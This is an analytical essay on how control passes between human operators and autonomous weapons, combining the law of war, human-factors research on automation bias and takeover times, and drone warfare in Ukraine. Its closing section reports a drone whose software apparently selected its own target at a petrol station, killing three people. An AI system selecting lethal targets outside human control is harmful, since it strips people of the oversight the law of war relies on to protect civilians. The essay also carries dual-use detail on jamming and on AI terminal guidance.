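# Failed Handoffs Between Humans and Machines in Autonomous Weapons, and Their Status in the Law of War

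## What is a handoff between human and machine, and which laws of war bear on it?

A handoff is a transfer of control, or of a decision, between a person and an automated system, in either direction. It fails when it comes too late, does not happen, or leaves the new controller without the understanding or the means to act well. Pilots and drivers have died in such failures. In a weapon, such a failure can kill people whom the law of war protects, which raises the question of what that law required of the weapon's users.

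In a hypothetical case, an air-defence battery is guarding an airfield at night. Its commander has put it in automatic mode, so the computer will fire on anything it classes as an incoming missile unless someone stops it. A track labelled "hostile" appears on the screen, and the operator, the soldier supervising the weapon, has nine seconds before launch. She notices that the track is slow and is descending towards a civilian runway, so it may be an airliner. To stop the launch, she has to doubt the label, find the hold key and press it in time for the command to reach the launcher. Those nine seconds are her time to intervene, the interval in which an operator can still stop or change a strike.

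### The forms a handoff takes

Control of the battery first passed from human to machine when the commander switched on automatic mode. This was activation, the human act after which a weapon needs no further human input to select and strike targets. Control can also pass to the machine without anyone's order. If jamming, terrain or a malfunction breaks the connection to a remotely piloted drone (a lost link), the drone's software may take over. Whether the drone then flies home, circles or continues the attack depends on how people programmed it.

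A machine can also hand control or a decision to a human by raising an alert or requesting input. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off or obtain further input from the operator. Requesting input helps only if the operator is within reach and knows enough to answer. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* describes a civil aviation crew who lacked that knowledge. In 2009 the airspeed indicators of Air France Flight 447 froze, the autopilot lost the data it needed and disengaged, and the startled pilots never worked out what had happened. They stalled the aircraft and it crashed into the sea, killing 228 people.

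The operator in the invented battery has a different task. Her screen shows no fault and no request, so she has to discover the mistake herself and step in. Breaking Defense gives a fatal Tesla crash as a civilian counterpart. The car's Autopilot apparently could not tell a white trailer from the bright sky behind it, and neither it nor the driver braked. Attention, trust and training all affect how fast people react, but an unprompted intervention has an extra difficulty because there is no alert that engineers could make earlier or clearer.

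The Department of Defense's definition of "failure" includes "faulty human-machine interaction", jamming and degraded communications, as well as malfunctions and coding errors. Under this definition, a failed handoff can count as a failure of the weapon system, not just an operator error, even if every component works.

### Degrees of human control

Most writers classify weapons by a person's role in the "loop" of selecting and striking targets. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), a think-tank working paper, gives the usual definitions. With a human in the loop, the weapon strikes only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that a person has chosen. With a human on the loop, also called supervisory control, the machine selects and strikes targets by itself while a person watches and can halt it. With the human out of the loop, the machine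 selects and strikes targets and no one can monitor it and intervene.

If the operator freezes, a battery that needs her approval for each shot does not fire. If she can only veto shots, it fires, and if she has no controls, it fires whatever she does. If her approval is required, freezing may let a real missile through and kill the people the battery was protecting, which is why armed forces accept the veto in air defence. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 states with supervised defensive systems in service or development, including the American Patriot and Aegis, and explained that incoming fire leaves too little time for a person to approve each interception. They also conceded that the supervisor may act too late to prevent the first wrong engagement and be able to prevent only the next. The Department of Defense's definition of an operator-supervised weapon also allows for some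 damage, since it requires that operators be able to end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

Approving a target is different from being able to stop a strike, though discussions of the human's place in the loop often treat them as the same. Scharre and Horowitz describe a pilot who uses radar data to pick out an enemy aircraft beyond visual range and fires a missile at it. The missile flies to a point in space and switches on its seeker, and the pilot may have no way to recall it. The Department of Defense classes such "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target and relies on tactics to make sure that nothing else is in the seeker's view. So a weapon with a human in the loop can leave less chance of correction after launch than a supervised gun does, and some cruise missiles fly for hours.

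The phrase "out of the loop" is also ambiguous. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites a definition of out-of-the-loop weapons as robots that can select targets and deliver force "without any human input or interaction". Taken literally, this definition fits no existing weapon, because a person always decides to launch or emplace the weapon. The phrase makes sense only when applied to a named task after activation. Scharre and Horowitz illustrate this with a toaster and a mine. Both run on a simple switch with no human involved once they are on, but their risks are very different.

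A US Defense Department official added to the confusion by describing the directive as maintaining that a human operator "has always been in the loop" (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, June 2026). Horowitz (2025) had already argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy contains no such requirement, and the directive's wording supports him. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and requires senior review of many weapons that choose their own targets, but not of supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming fire.

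These definitions may change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The following month, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tightening the terms, because people routinely use "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably.

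### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote the law of war, defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, after a person activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Many states share this definition, which appears in the ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025. The weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a target profile, which is a general pattern such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

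This definition does not require artificial intelligence. A mine meets it, since the victim's weight or presence triggers the explosion. Close-in weapon systems, the rapid-firing guns that protect ships from incoming missiles, also meet it when they run in automatic mode. Some loitering munitions do too. The Israeli Harpy, for example, flies a search pattern over a wide area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. These weapons differ in how much human supervision they have. A sailor can suspend the gun's fire, while nobody supervises a typical mine, and Scharre and Horowitz classify the Harpy as a human-out-of-the-loop weapon. A weapon is not autonomous in the ICRC's sense merely because it navigates by autopilot or homes in on a target that a person has already picked.

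As of March 2026, international forums still had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The US Department of Defense's definition is close to the ICRC's and expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them, but its directive leaves out mines. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) objected to any definition that captures large numbers of existing weapons, arguing that it misses what people fear about future ones. Their objection is fair in a treaty debate over "killer robots", but the broad definition is more useful for studying handoffs because a supervised gun already poses the problem of the nine seconds.

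Decision-support software falls outside the ICRC's definition because it helps people decide, for instance by identifying or ranking possible targets, and a person then orders the strike. But this distinction depends on how carefully that person checks the software's recommendations. An operator who accepts every recommendation unchecked, a tendency known as automation bias, has in practice left the choice to the machine. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 think-tank paper, proposes treating the software "kill chain", the sequence that leads from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring much decision-support software inside the definition.

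### The law of war and its rules on attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. It binds every party, whether a state or a non-state armed group, and applies equally to the side that started the war and the side that was attacked.

The laws of war come mainly from treaties, which bind the states that ratify them, and from custom, which grows out of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. Human Rights First's *Weak Spots for Human Rights Protections* calls custom "no less binding" than treaties. The main treaty on attacks in wars between states is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Nearly all states have joined the Protocol.

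The United States has not ratified the protocol. It took full part in the negotiations, as the ILA American Branch (2016), a body of international lawyers, points out. It signed on 12 December 1977, the day the protocol opened for signature, according to a paper on the Chatham House website. The protocol therefore does not bind the United States as a treaty, but customary law does. The Lieber Institute's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual* (2024) explains that a party that has not ratified a treaty may need to look to custom for the rules that apply to it, and that custom can fill gaps even between states that have all ratified.

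It is harder to say which of the protocol's provisions have become customary law. The ICRC has published a numbered list of customary rules, but the US government declined to accept the list's conclusions without further analysis. The US government also had no single authoritative list of its own when *The Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities in Additional Protocol I* appeared in a 2011 yearbook. The paper surveyed official US documents to help fill that gap. The dispute is less about the three basic rules on attacks than about their details, since the Pentagon's Law of War Manual treats distinction and proportionality as principles of the law of war.

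The rule of distinction, in Articles 48, 51 and 52 of the protocol, requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage at the time. Article 41 protects anyone who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture.

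Proportionality, in Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii), forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker has to make this comparison before the attack, based on what is reasonably foreseeable, so the actual damage does not determine whether the attack was lawful.

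Article 57, on precautions, requires constant care to spare civilians and all feasible measures to avoid or at least minimise harm to them. These duties range from verifying the target to cancelling an attack that turns out to be unlawful. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, considering both military and humanitarian factors.

### Why a failed handoff becomes a legal question

These rules address people. Article 57(2) speaks of "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC concludes that commanders and combatants must themselves judge whether an attack is lawful and answer for that judgement. Machines may carry out technical tasks along the way. A soldier with a rifle fires moments after making the judgement, but the user of an autonomous weapon makes it at activation, and the strike may come much later, against something nobody had yet identified. The commander of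 the invented battery may have had good reason to choose automatic mode at eight in the evening, when no civil flights were due. If an airliner diverts to the runway at midnight, the operator's veto is the only remaining way for that fact to affect the launch.

No treaty states how much ability to intervene a person must have. In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, McFarland derives a standard from the legal duties themselves. He argues that people responsible for an attack must keep the "practical ability" to meet their legal obligations, which requires sufficient information about the attack and the weapon's behaviour, and sufficient power to affect that behaviour as circumstances change. An operator who sees only the label "hostile" lacks sufficient information, and even one who recognises the airliner does not have sufficient power if their command arrives after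 launch.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, reach a similar standard but base it on a study of how armed forces use existing weapons. They call for informed and conscious decisions by operators who know enough about the target, weapon and context to ensure that the action is lawful. They also call for the weapon to be tested and the operators trained, so the outcome of the nine seconds depends partly on testing and training done months earlier.

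McFarland's standard requires the responsible person to manage risk by watching for developments that would make a violation unacceptably likely and responding to them. He stops short of requiring that someone always be able to intervene. Armed forces use missiles that nobody can steer in flight and leave mines unattended for long periods, and states often tolerate this. Autonomy adds risks of its own, including a "runaway failure" that nobody is in a position to stop.

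How far the law goes beyond that depends on its nature, which is disputed. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) found no general answer in IHL to what human involvement an attack requires. They suggest that some states and experts may see IHL as concerned only with effects, while others may hold that it also demands human evaluation and judgement. On the first view, an army may use any mixture of people and machines as long as the expected and actual results are lawful, and a failed handoff matters only for the unlawful harm it makes likely. On the second, the battery's nine seconds could be a legal problem even when the track really is a missile, unless the commander's judgement at activation was enough.

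## Why do people fail to take control in time?

The operator of the invented air-defence battery has nine seconds to notice, understand, decide and act. Drivers go through similar stages when they take back control of an automated car. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) list perceiving the signal, processing it, choosing a response, moving hands and feet back to the controls, and steering or braking. People can fail at any stage, and a delay at one leaves less time for the rest.

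*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described many of these failures in industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they "cannot think how to automate". Those tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over is harder than routine control because something has already gone wrong, and an operator who only watches gets little practice at either.

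*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) applied this research to air defence for the US Army. Crews who once dealt with one threat after another now supervise a computer that handles many. The paper uses a ten-level scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. The battery is at level six, where the computer gives the operator "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution".

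### Noticing

Vigilance experiments, which Bainbridge traces to Mackworth (1950), showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An air-defence crew may be on alert all night. Breaking Defense quotes Major General Michael Vane of the US Army describing the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic". Some industrial plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

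Bainbridge proposed an automatic alarm with a sound signal, but someone then has to notice when the alarm itself is broken. An alarm would also not help the operator of an air-defense battery whose computer had mistaken an airliner for a missile, because a computer able to detect that mistake would not have made it. Automation can also hide a fault while it develops. Bainbridge described control systems that compensate for a drifting value, so the operator sees no trend until the process is beyond control.

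People stop checking a machine that has always worked, which makes them less likely to take control in time. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, call it an error of omission when a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert. People sometimes ignore alerts too. The driver in the fatal Tesla crash involving the white trailer had been watching a film and had ignored several warnings to keep his hands on the wheel. In the weeks before the crash, Tesla's president tested the system and admitted in an email that he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

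### Understanding

An operator who notices something odd still has to make sense of it, which requires what researchers call situation awareness. Hawley and colleagues use the psychologist Mica Endsley's definition, in which situation awareness means perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean and predicting what they will do next. For the battery's operator, that means seeing the slow track, recognising that it is probably an airliner and foreseeing that it will still be in the missile's path after launch.

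Operators need time to build a picture of a system's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually run plants might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over at once cannot do this, so they act on minimal information.

People displaced by automation can lose awareness and manual skill. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* calls this "out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity" and cites a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris that tested it. Participants did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions, and kept varying amounts of control. Endsley and Kiris then made the expert system fail. People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide what to do after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended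 heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to the change from actively working on a problem to passively receiving the answer.

Leaving people part of the work may keep them better prepared to take control. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) studied this kind of shared control in a dynamic control task. But *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* found few systematic studies of the question, and their results were mixed. The evidence is therefore too weak to assume that a crew that approves each shot understands the air picture much better than a crew that can only veto.

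Even an operator who understands the air picture may misjudge what the machine is about to do, because its behaviour depends on its mode. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 were used to a mode in which the flight computer blocked dangerous commands. In the emergency mode, which they had experienced only in simulators, it let them pull the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, list a 1992 Airbus crash near Strasbourg as another possible case of mode error. The crew apparently set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees.

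The dangerous mistake with a weapon is to think it needs approval to fire when it is in automatic mode. An operator who believes this will take her time because she thinks nothing will happen until she acts. This kind of confusion contributed to one of the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

### Deciding

An operator who suspects that the target is an airliner still has to trust her own judgement over the computer's. Automation bias makes this harder. Kahn and colleagues call it an error of commission when a person follows a machine's incorrect directions. Bainbridge saw another reason for deference. An organisation installs a computer because it decides faster and takes more factors into account than a person can, so the person cannot check its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they look acceptable.

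In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) surveyed 9,000 adults to study who defers to AI, with 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Respondents had to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI, and were told that the adviser's competence was higher or lower. As Horowitz and Kahn expected, reliance on AI followed a curve as experience increased. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task, general trust in AI and the description of the adviser also affected the answers.

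The finding is a concern for any army that gives its crews a short introduction to a new system, because people with a little knowledge of AI over-relied on it the most. It is less certain that the finding applies to military crews. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and there is no reason to expect them to do it differently. But a general background in AI differs from training on one weapon and its known faults, and survey respondents do not answer to a commander.

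*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people defer to a machine's advice. In the first experiment, 135 participants each completed 12 rounds of a simulated drone mission. In each round they saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with an ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A humanoid robot, which had introduced itself as capable but fallible, agreed or disagreed at random, though participants did not know its opinions were random. The participant could then change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

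Participants' first answers were right 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases and their choice about killing in 61.9%. Their accuracy fell to 53.8%, little better than chance. When the robot agreed, they kept their answer 98.8% of the time. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. In a second experiment, which compared more and less humanlike virtual robots, participants again reversed themselves in most cases when the robot disagreed.

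Some of this deference was reasonable given what the participants knew. If a person who is right 72% of the time disagrees with an equally good adviser, the two answers are equally likely to be correct. The participants could not find out that this adviser was worthless, because the experimenters never told them which answers had been right. The participants also changed wrong answers more readily than right ones. If they had changed both equally often, accuracy after a disagreement would have dropped to about 46%.

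More troublingly, participants who gave in adopted the robot's answer without becoming any surer that it was correct. They rated their confidence at about 49 out of 100 before hearing the robot and about 48 afterwards. An operator may likewise have real doubts about a "hostile" label and still let the launch go ahead. However, participants who had first seen civilians were less likely to change their minds than those who had first seen enemies, so the robot's disagreement was less likely to move people towards killing than away from it.

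Holbrook and colleagues made the images hard to remember on purpose and let participants think for as long as they liked. They were not trying to imitate real targeting. The experiment therefore shows how people treat advice when they are unsure, but it did not test how a deadline would affect them. Horowitz and Kahn write that earlier research suggests time pressure makes automation bias more likely.

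A 2025 field study, *Robots in the moral loop*, found more resistance to machine advice. Participants faced military dilemmas that set saving the most lives against moral rules, and received advice from a robot or a human. Those advised by the robot often questioned whether it should advise them at all. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and none reported following the robot blindly. These findings limit where Holbrook's result applies more than they contradict it, because the questions were moral ones and people's stated reasons may differ from what moved them. Another participant called the robot "useful for intel", which is the kind of advice the battery's computer gives when it labels a track.

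### Acting

The last step in taking control of a weapon seems easy, since pressing a key takes little skill. Bainbridge was writing about operators who had to control a whole process by hand. An experienced operator brings the process smoothly to its new level with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills, especially timing, deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. When the process then fluctuates, the operator cannot tell whether the plant is faulty or their own correction was clumsy.

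Operators also lose knowledge they rarely use. Bainbridge observed that people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and that they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. For the battery's operator, this knowledge includes which tracks the computer tends to misread and what the hold key will and will not stop. The first supervisors of an automated system often ran its manual predecessor and can draw on that experience, but their successors have no such experience. Hawley later said, in a passage quoted by Breaking Defense, that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

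### How long drivers take

Researchers have measured takeovers far more often in cars than in weapons. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times. They measured takeover time from a warning or a critical event on the road until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean was 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

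The range is so wide partly because drivers use the time they have. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. In studies that compared long and short time budgets, drivers with the long budget took 1.35 seconds more, probably because they checked their mirrors and settled into position first. Drivers also took 1.33 seconds longer when they were holding a device such as a phone. They were one second faster the second time they had to take over, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request.

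Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over 0.58 seconds sooner on average when they received a takeover request than when they did not. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports a much larger effect, with alerts reducing takeover time by 64.7%. In the few studies that compared types of signal, drivers responded 1.41 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request.

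*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets time limits for returning control to the driver in cars that keep their lane by themselves on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. When the driver must take over, the car issues a "transition demand" and continues to drive. It must intensify the warning within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a manoeuvre to stop, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began, unless there is a severe failure. The car must also check beforehand that the driver is ready to take over. If it has not detected at least two signs of this in the past 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, it treats the driver as unavailable and issues a warning.

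Ten seconds is well above the average of 2.72 seconds, but neither figure is the threshold for a safe takeover. Crashes come from the slowest drivers, and the averages are too low because some experiments left out people who never reacted. Zhang and colleagues therefore declined to derive a safe time budget from their data. Among the earlier reviewers they cite, however, one group judged anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another considered ten seconds adequate.

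### Why a fast reaction can be a bad takeover

Reaction time measures how soon a driver first touches the controls, not whether the driver does the right thing. In several of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers who had little time or a heavy mental load responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering violently. Short reaction times may even be a sign of danger, since people react fastest in emergencies. Zhang and colleagues concluded that designers should make sure drivers have enough time, and should not necessarily aim for a low average reaction time.

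Reaction time alone is also a poor measure of how well an operator uses the hold key. An operator who hit it within two seconds of every "hostile" label would react quickly but stop the battery from defending anything. She takes over well only if she stops mistaken launches and lets the others go ahead. To measure this, a tester would have to mix real threats with false ones and count both the mistaken launches she allows and the correct ones she stops.

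### What does not carry over from cars to weapons

Some of the driving results probably apply to weapons, because they concern people more than vehicles. Operators, like drivers, should respond more slowly when they are busy with something else and faster when they expect trouble. Their response times should also vary more when the average is longer. In the driving data, the average and the spread rose together, with a correlation of 0.82, so a task with a longer average response time also tends to produce more very late responses.

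These takeover times do not apply to the battery's operator. Of the 520 averages, 486 came from tests in which the car signaled the driver to take over, and the operator gets no such signal. Nearly all the tests took place in simulators. In most studies the same people also went through several conditions, so they had reason to expect an emergency, while an operator may encounter a misidentified airliner once in a career or never.

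A driver who looks up can usually see the obstacle, but a weapon operator sees a symbol that the computer has produced from radar data. This may be the same data that misled the computer, and the operator may have no independent information to check the symbol against. The enemy may also be trying to deceive the sensors, a problem drivers do not normally face.

Cars also have a fallback that is usually acceptable, which is to stop. The UK government's *Revised monitoring and control tests and assessment of ALKS* warns that a vehicle standing in its lane endangers those approaching from behind, but stopping is normally better than driving on without a driver. An air-defence battery that holds fire may let a real missile through, so the operator needs to understand the track before she acts. Finally, a soldier may need permission to act, whereas a driver can brake without it.

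### A time budget for a veto

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a defensive system launches 30 seconds after it labels a track hostile unless its operator halts it. She needs 5 seconds to notice that something is wrong and 15 to understand what the track is. Her orders require her to consult the command post, which takes 10 seconds, and pressing the key and confirming takes 2. The total is 32 seconds, so her halt command arrives two seconds after the launch.

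If the operator follows her orders and works at her normal pace, she cannot use the 30-second veto that this system's manual would describe, even though she is alert, competent and right about the track. On paper, the system still has a human on the loop.

Suppose a better display cuts the time the operator needs to understand the situation from 15 seconds to 8, for instance by showing the track's speed, height and distance from civil air routes next to the label. Or suppose the commander delegates authority to the operator, so she no longer has to consult anyone.

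| Arrangement | Notice | Understand | Consult | Act | Total | Time left before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 s | 15 s | 10 s | 2 s | 32 s | None (2 s late) |
| Better display | 5 s | 8 s | 10 s | 2 s | 25 s | 5 s |
| Delegated authority | 5 s | 15 s | 0 s | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Both changes | 5 s | 8 s | 0 s | 2 s | 15 s | 15 s |

Either change alone makes the veto usable, but only if every step takes its usual time. If the operator's attention has drifted and noticing takes 15 seconds instead of 5, the total is 35 seconds with the better display alone and 32 with delegated authority alone, both too late. With both changes, the total is 25 seconds and the veto still arrives in time. A designer who plans with average times will therefore overestimate how often the veto works, especially where the margin is small.

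Better displays and delegation to the operator both have drawbacks. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites three decades of research on how much displays, people's mental models of the machine and their trust in it affect awareness. But a display can save time by making the computer's label more convincing, and if the label is wrong, the operator reaches the wrong conclusion sooner. Delegation removes the delay of consulting the command post, but it also removes a second opinion, and the command post may be the only place where someone knows that a civil flight has diverted.

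A commander could also let the operator halt the launch first and consult afterwards. If she presses the key as soon as she notices something odd, the halt takes effect after 7 seconds, and she can then work out what the track is. This works if the track is an airliner, but a missile would keep approaching while she decides.

Bainbridge thought a person could not usefully intervene in failures that develop within a few seconds. She held that a process that can fail this quickly needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the process if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

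## How does an operator lose the ability to intervene?

Even an attentive, well-trained operator may be unable to stop a strike. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that effective control over an autonomous system requires the operator to be able to predict what the system will do, including when it will fail, and to correct it when it goes wrong. A broken communications link takes away the ability to correct. Speed and large numbers can also take it away, even while the link works. If the system's behaviour is opaque, the operator may be able to intervene but not know that she should.

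### Why links break

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 CSIS study, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It describes several ways a pilot can lose contact with a drone. Jammers drown out the pilot's commands by transmitting strong radio signals on the drone's frequencies. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres, and they use bigger jammers to cover much larger areas. Ukrainian jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones as well. Hills and buildings also block the signal.

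Even a working link can delay the signal by two or three seconds, so the pilot sees where a moving vehicle was a moment earlier. Portable jammers are a particular problem for human control because they cut the link just before impact, when the pilot would have the closest view of the target.

### What a weapon can do without its operator

The responses that engineers can program for a lost link differ mainly in who selects the target.

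| Programmed response | Who selects the target | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Abort the attack | Nobody, as there is no strike | The weapon still has to come down somewhere |
| Return to base | Nobody, as there is no strike | The enemy can defeat the attack by jamming alone |
| Wait for the link | A person, if the link returns | Fuel or battery may run out first |
| Self-destruct | Nobody, as there is no strike | The weapon is lost and debris may fall on people |
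| Continue to a chosen target | A person, before the link broke | Nobody can react if the situation changes |
| Search for a new target | The machine | Nobody can check what it has found |

The weapon selects its own target only if it searches for a new one, which US policy restricted in 2012 for some weapons on unmanned vehicles. If it continues to a target that a person has already chosen, that person can still no longer intervene. Self-destruction resembles an old treaty requirement that some mines and torpedoes become harmless once they are out of control.

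Some drones combine these responses. The VGI-9, a targeting system that Ukrainian forces use widely, shows the pilot how badly jamming is affecting the signal. The pilot can then switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area, while the choice of target stays with the pilot.

### Last-stage guidance in Ukraine

If drones had aborted or returned whenever they were jammed, jamming would have been a nearly complete defence, so both sides looked for a way for them to continue. They had most to gain with first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by live video and usually crashes into the target. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that FPV missions typically succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, and that highly skilled pilots reach only 30 to 50%. Russia introduced machine vision with its Lancet-3 munition in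 the second half of 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

A typical guidance module, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, consists of a camera and a small computer and costs about $50 to $100. The pilot finds a target, such as a truck, in a magnified part of the video and flips a switch. A red square appears around the target and the module takes over. One algorithm tracks the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps updating the target's outline. If the pilot locks on from outside a jammer's range, the drone can finish the attack without a signal.

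An operator can keep some control after a weapon locks on to its target. A pilot using the VGI-9 can still make small corrections while the link lasts. *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system* describes a similar arrangement for an interceptor drone. The operator confirms the target visually and presses "Intercept". The drone then flies to the target by itself, but the operator can still control its thrust and detonate it.

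In a hypothetical attack, a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour locks on to a truck from one kilometre away and will hit it in 36 seconds. A jammer beside the truck cuts the link for the last 300 metres. The pilot has about 25 seconds to call off the strike, or about 22 if the signal takes three seconds. If a bus stops beside the truck after that, the pilot can no longer stop the attack.

CSIS reports that automatic guidance raised drones' success rate from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, and that one or two drones can now do what took eight or nine. These figures are estimates, not results from controlled tests, and some of CSIS's interviewees sell the equipment. The figures also measure whether a drone hits within a "reasonable radius" of its target, not whether the pilot identified the target correctly. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot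 recalls a strike at 20 kilometres on what appeared to be a Russian tank and says it would have missed without the guidance. The guidance would have made a hit just as likely if the pilot had misidentified the target.

The technology spread quickly. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of nearly two million drones. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS that Ukraine wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance. Trench Art dates large-scale use to 2025 for short-range FPVs and to 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones, which include the American-developed Hornet. A defence source told Janes (2026) in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in about three months and that most of their strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting.

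### Locking on to a target and choosing one

A drone that locks on follows an object a person has picked. The ICRC's definition counts a drone as autonomous only if it finds its own match to a target profile. In mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that drones with machine vision could home in on a target after losing their signal but could not distinguish targets independently. CSIS found that year that people still made the decisions to engage.

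Reports from 2026 make the distinction harder to apply. Janes says the Hornet's optical system can detect, track and engage targets autonomously, while RSIS (2026) says that such drones home in "semi-autonomously". Both descriptions can be true if the software can find targets but a person normally picks one. Neither shows whether a person or the software picked the target in a particular strike. CSIS had described the final approach of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, as mainly manual. By June 2026 long-range drones were switching to autonomous control for the final approach and using software to identify military equipment, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026).

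The best-documented report of a machine choosing its target concerns a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026), in the New York Times story *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, gives the account of Ukrainian officials and drone experts. Russian operators programmed a Molniya drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Near the station, its software selected the exact target, most likely propane tanks, without human input. The drone hit a wall on the way and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men.

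Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives the evidence for this account. The drone was in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers in the drones, which had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The computer in the drone that killed the three people was not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts said they could read its stored terrain images and the code showing what kinds of target it had been trained to attack.

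There is strong evidence that these drones flew without a pilot. The claim that one of them selected its own target depends on the Ukrainian reading of the code, which outsiders have not published. The reporters examined two other drones from the attacks, and their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. People also made part of the choice by sending the drone to a petrol station. The deaths followed a collision with a wall. The case still shows how a person can choose the place while a machine chooses the object, so it is only partly true that a person chose the target.

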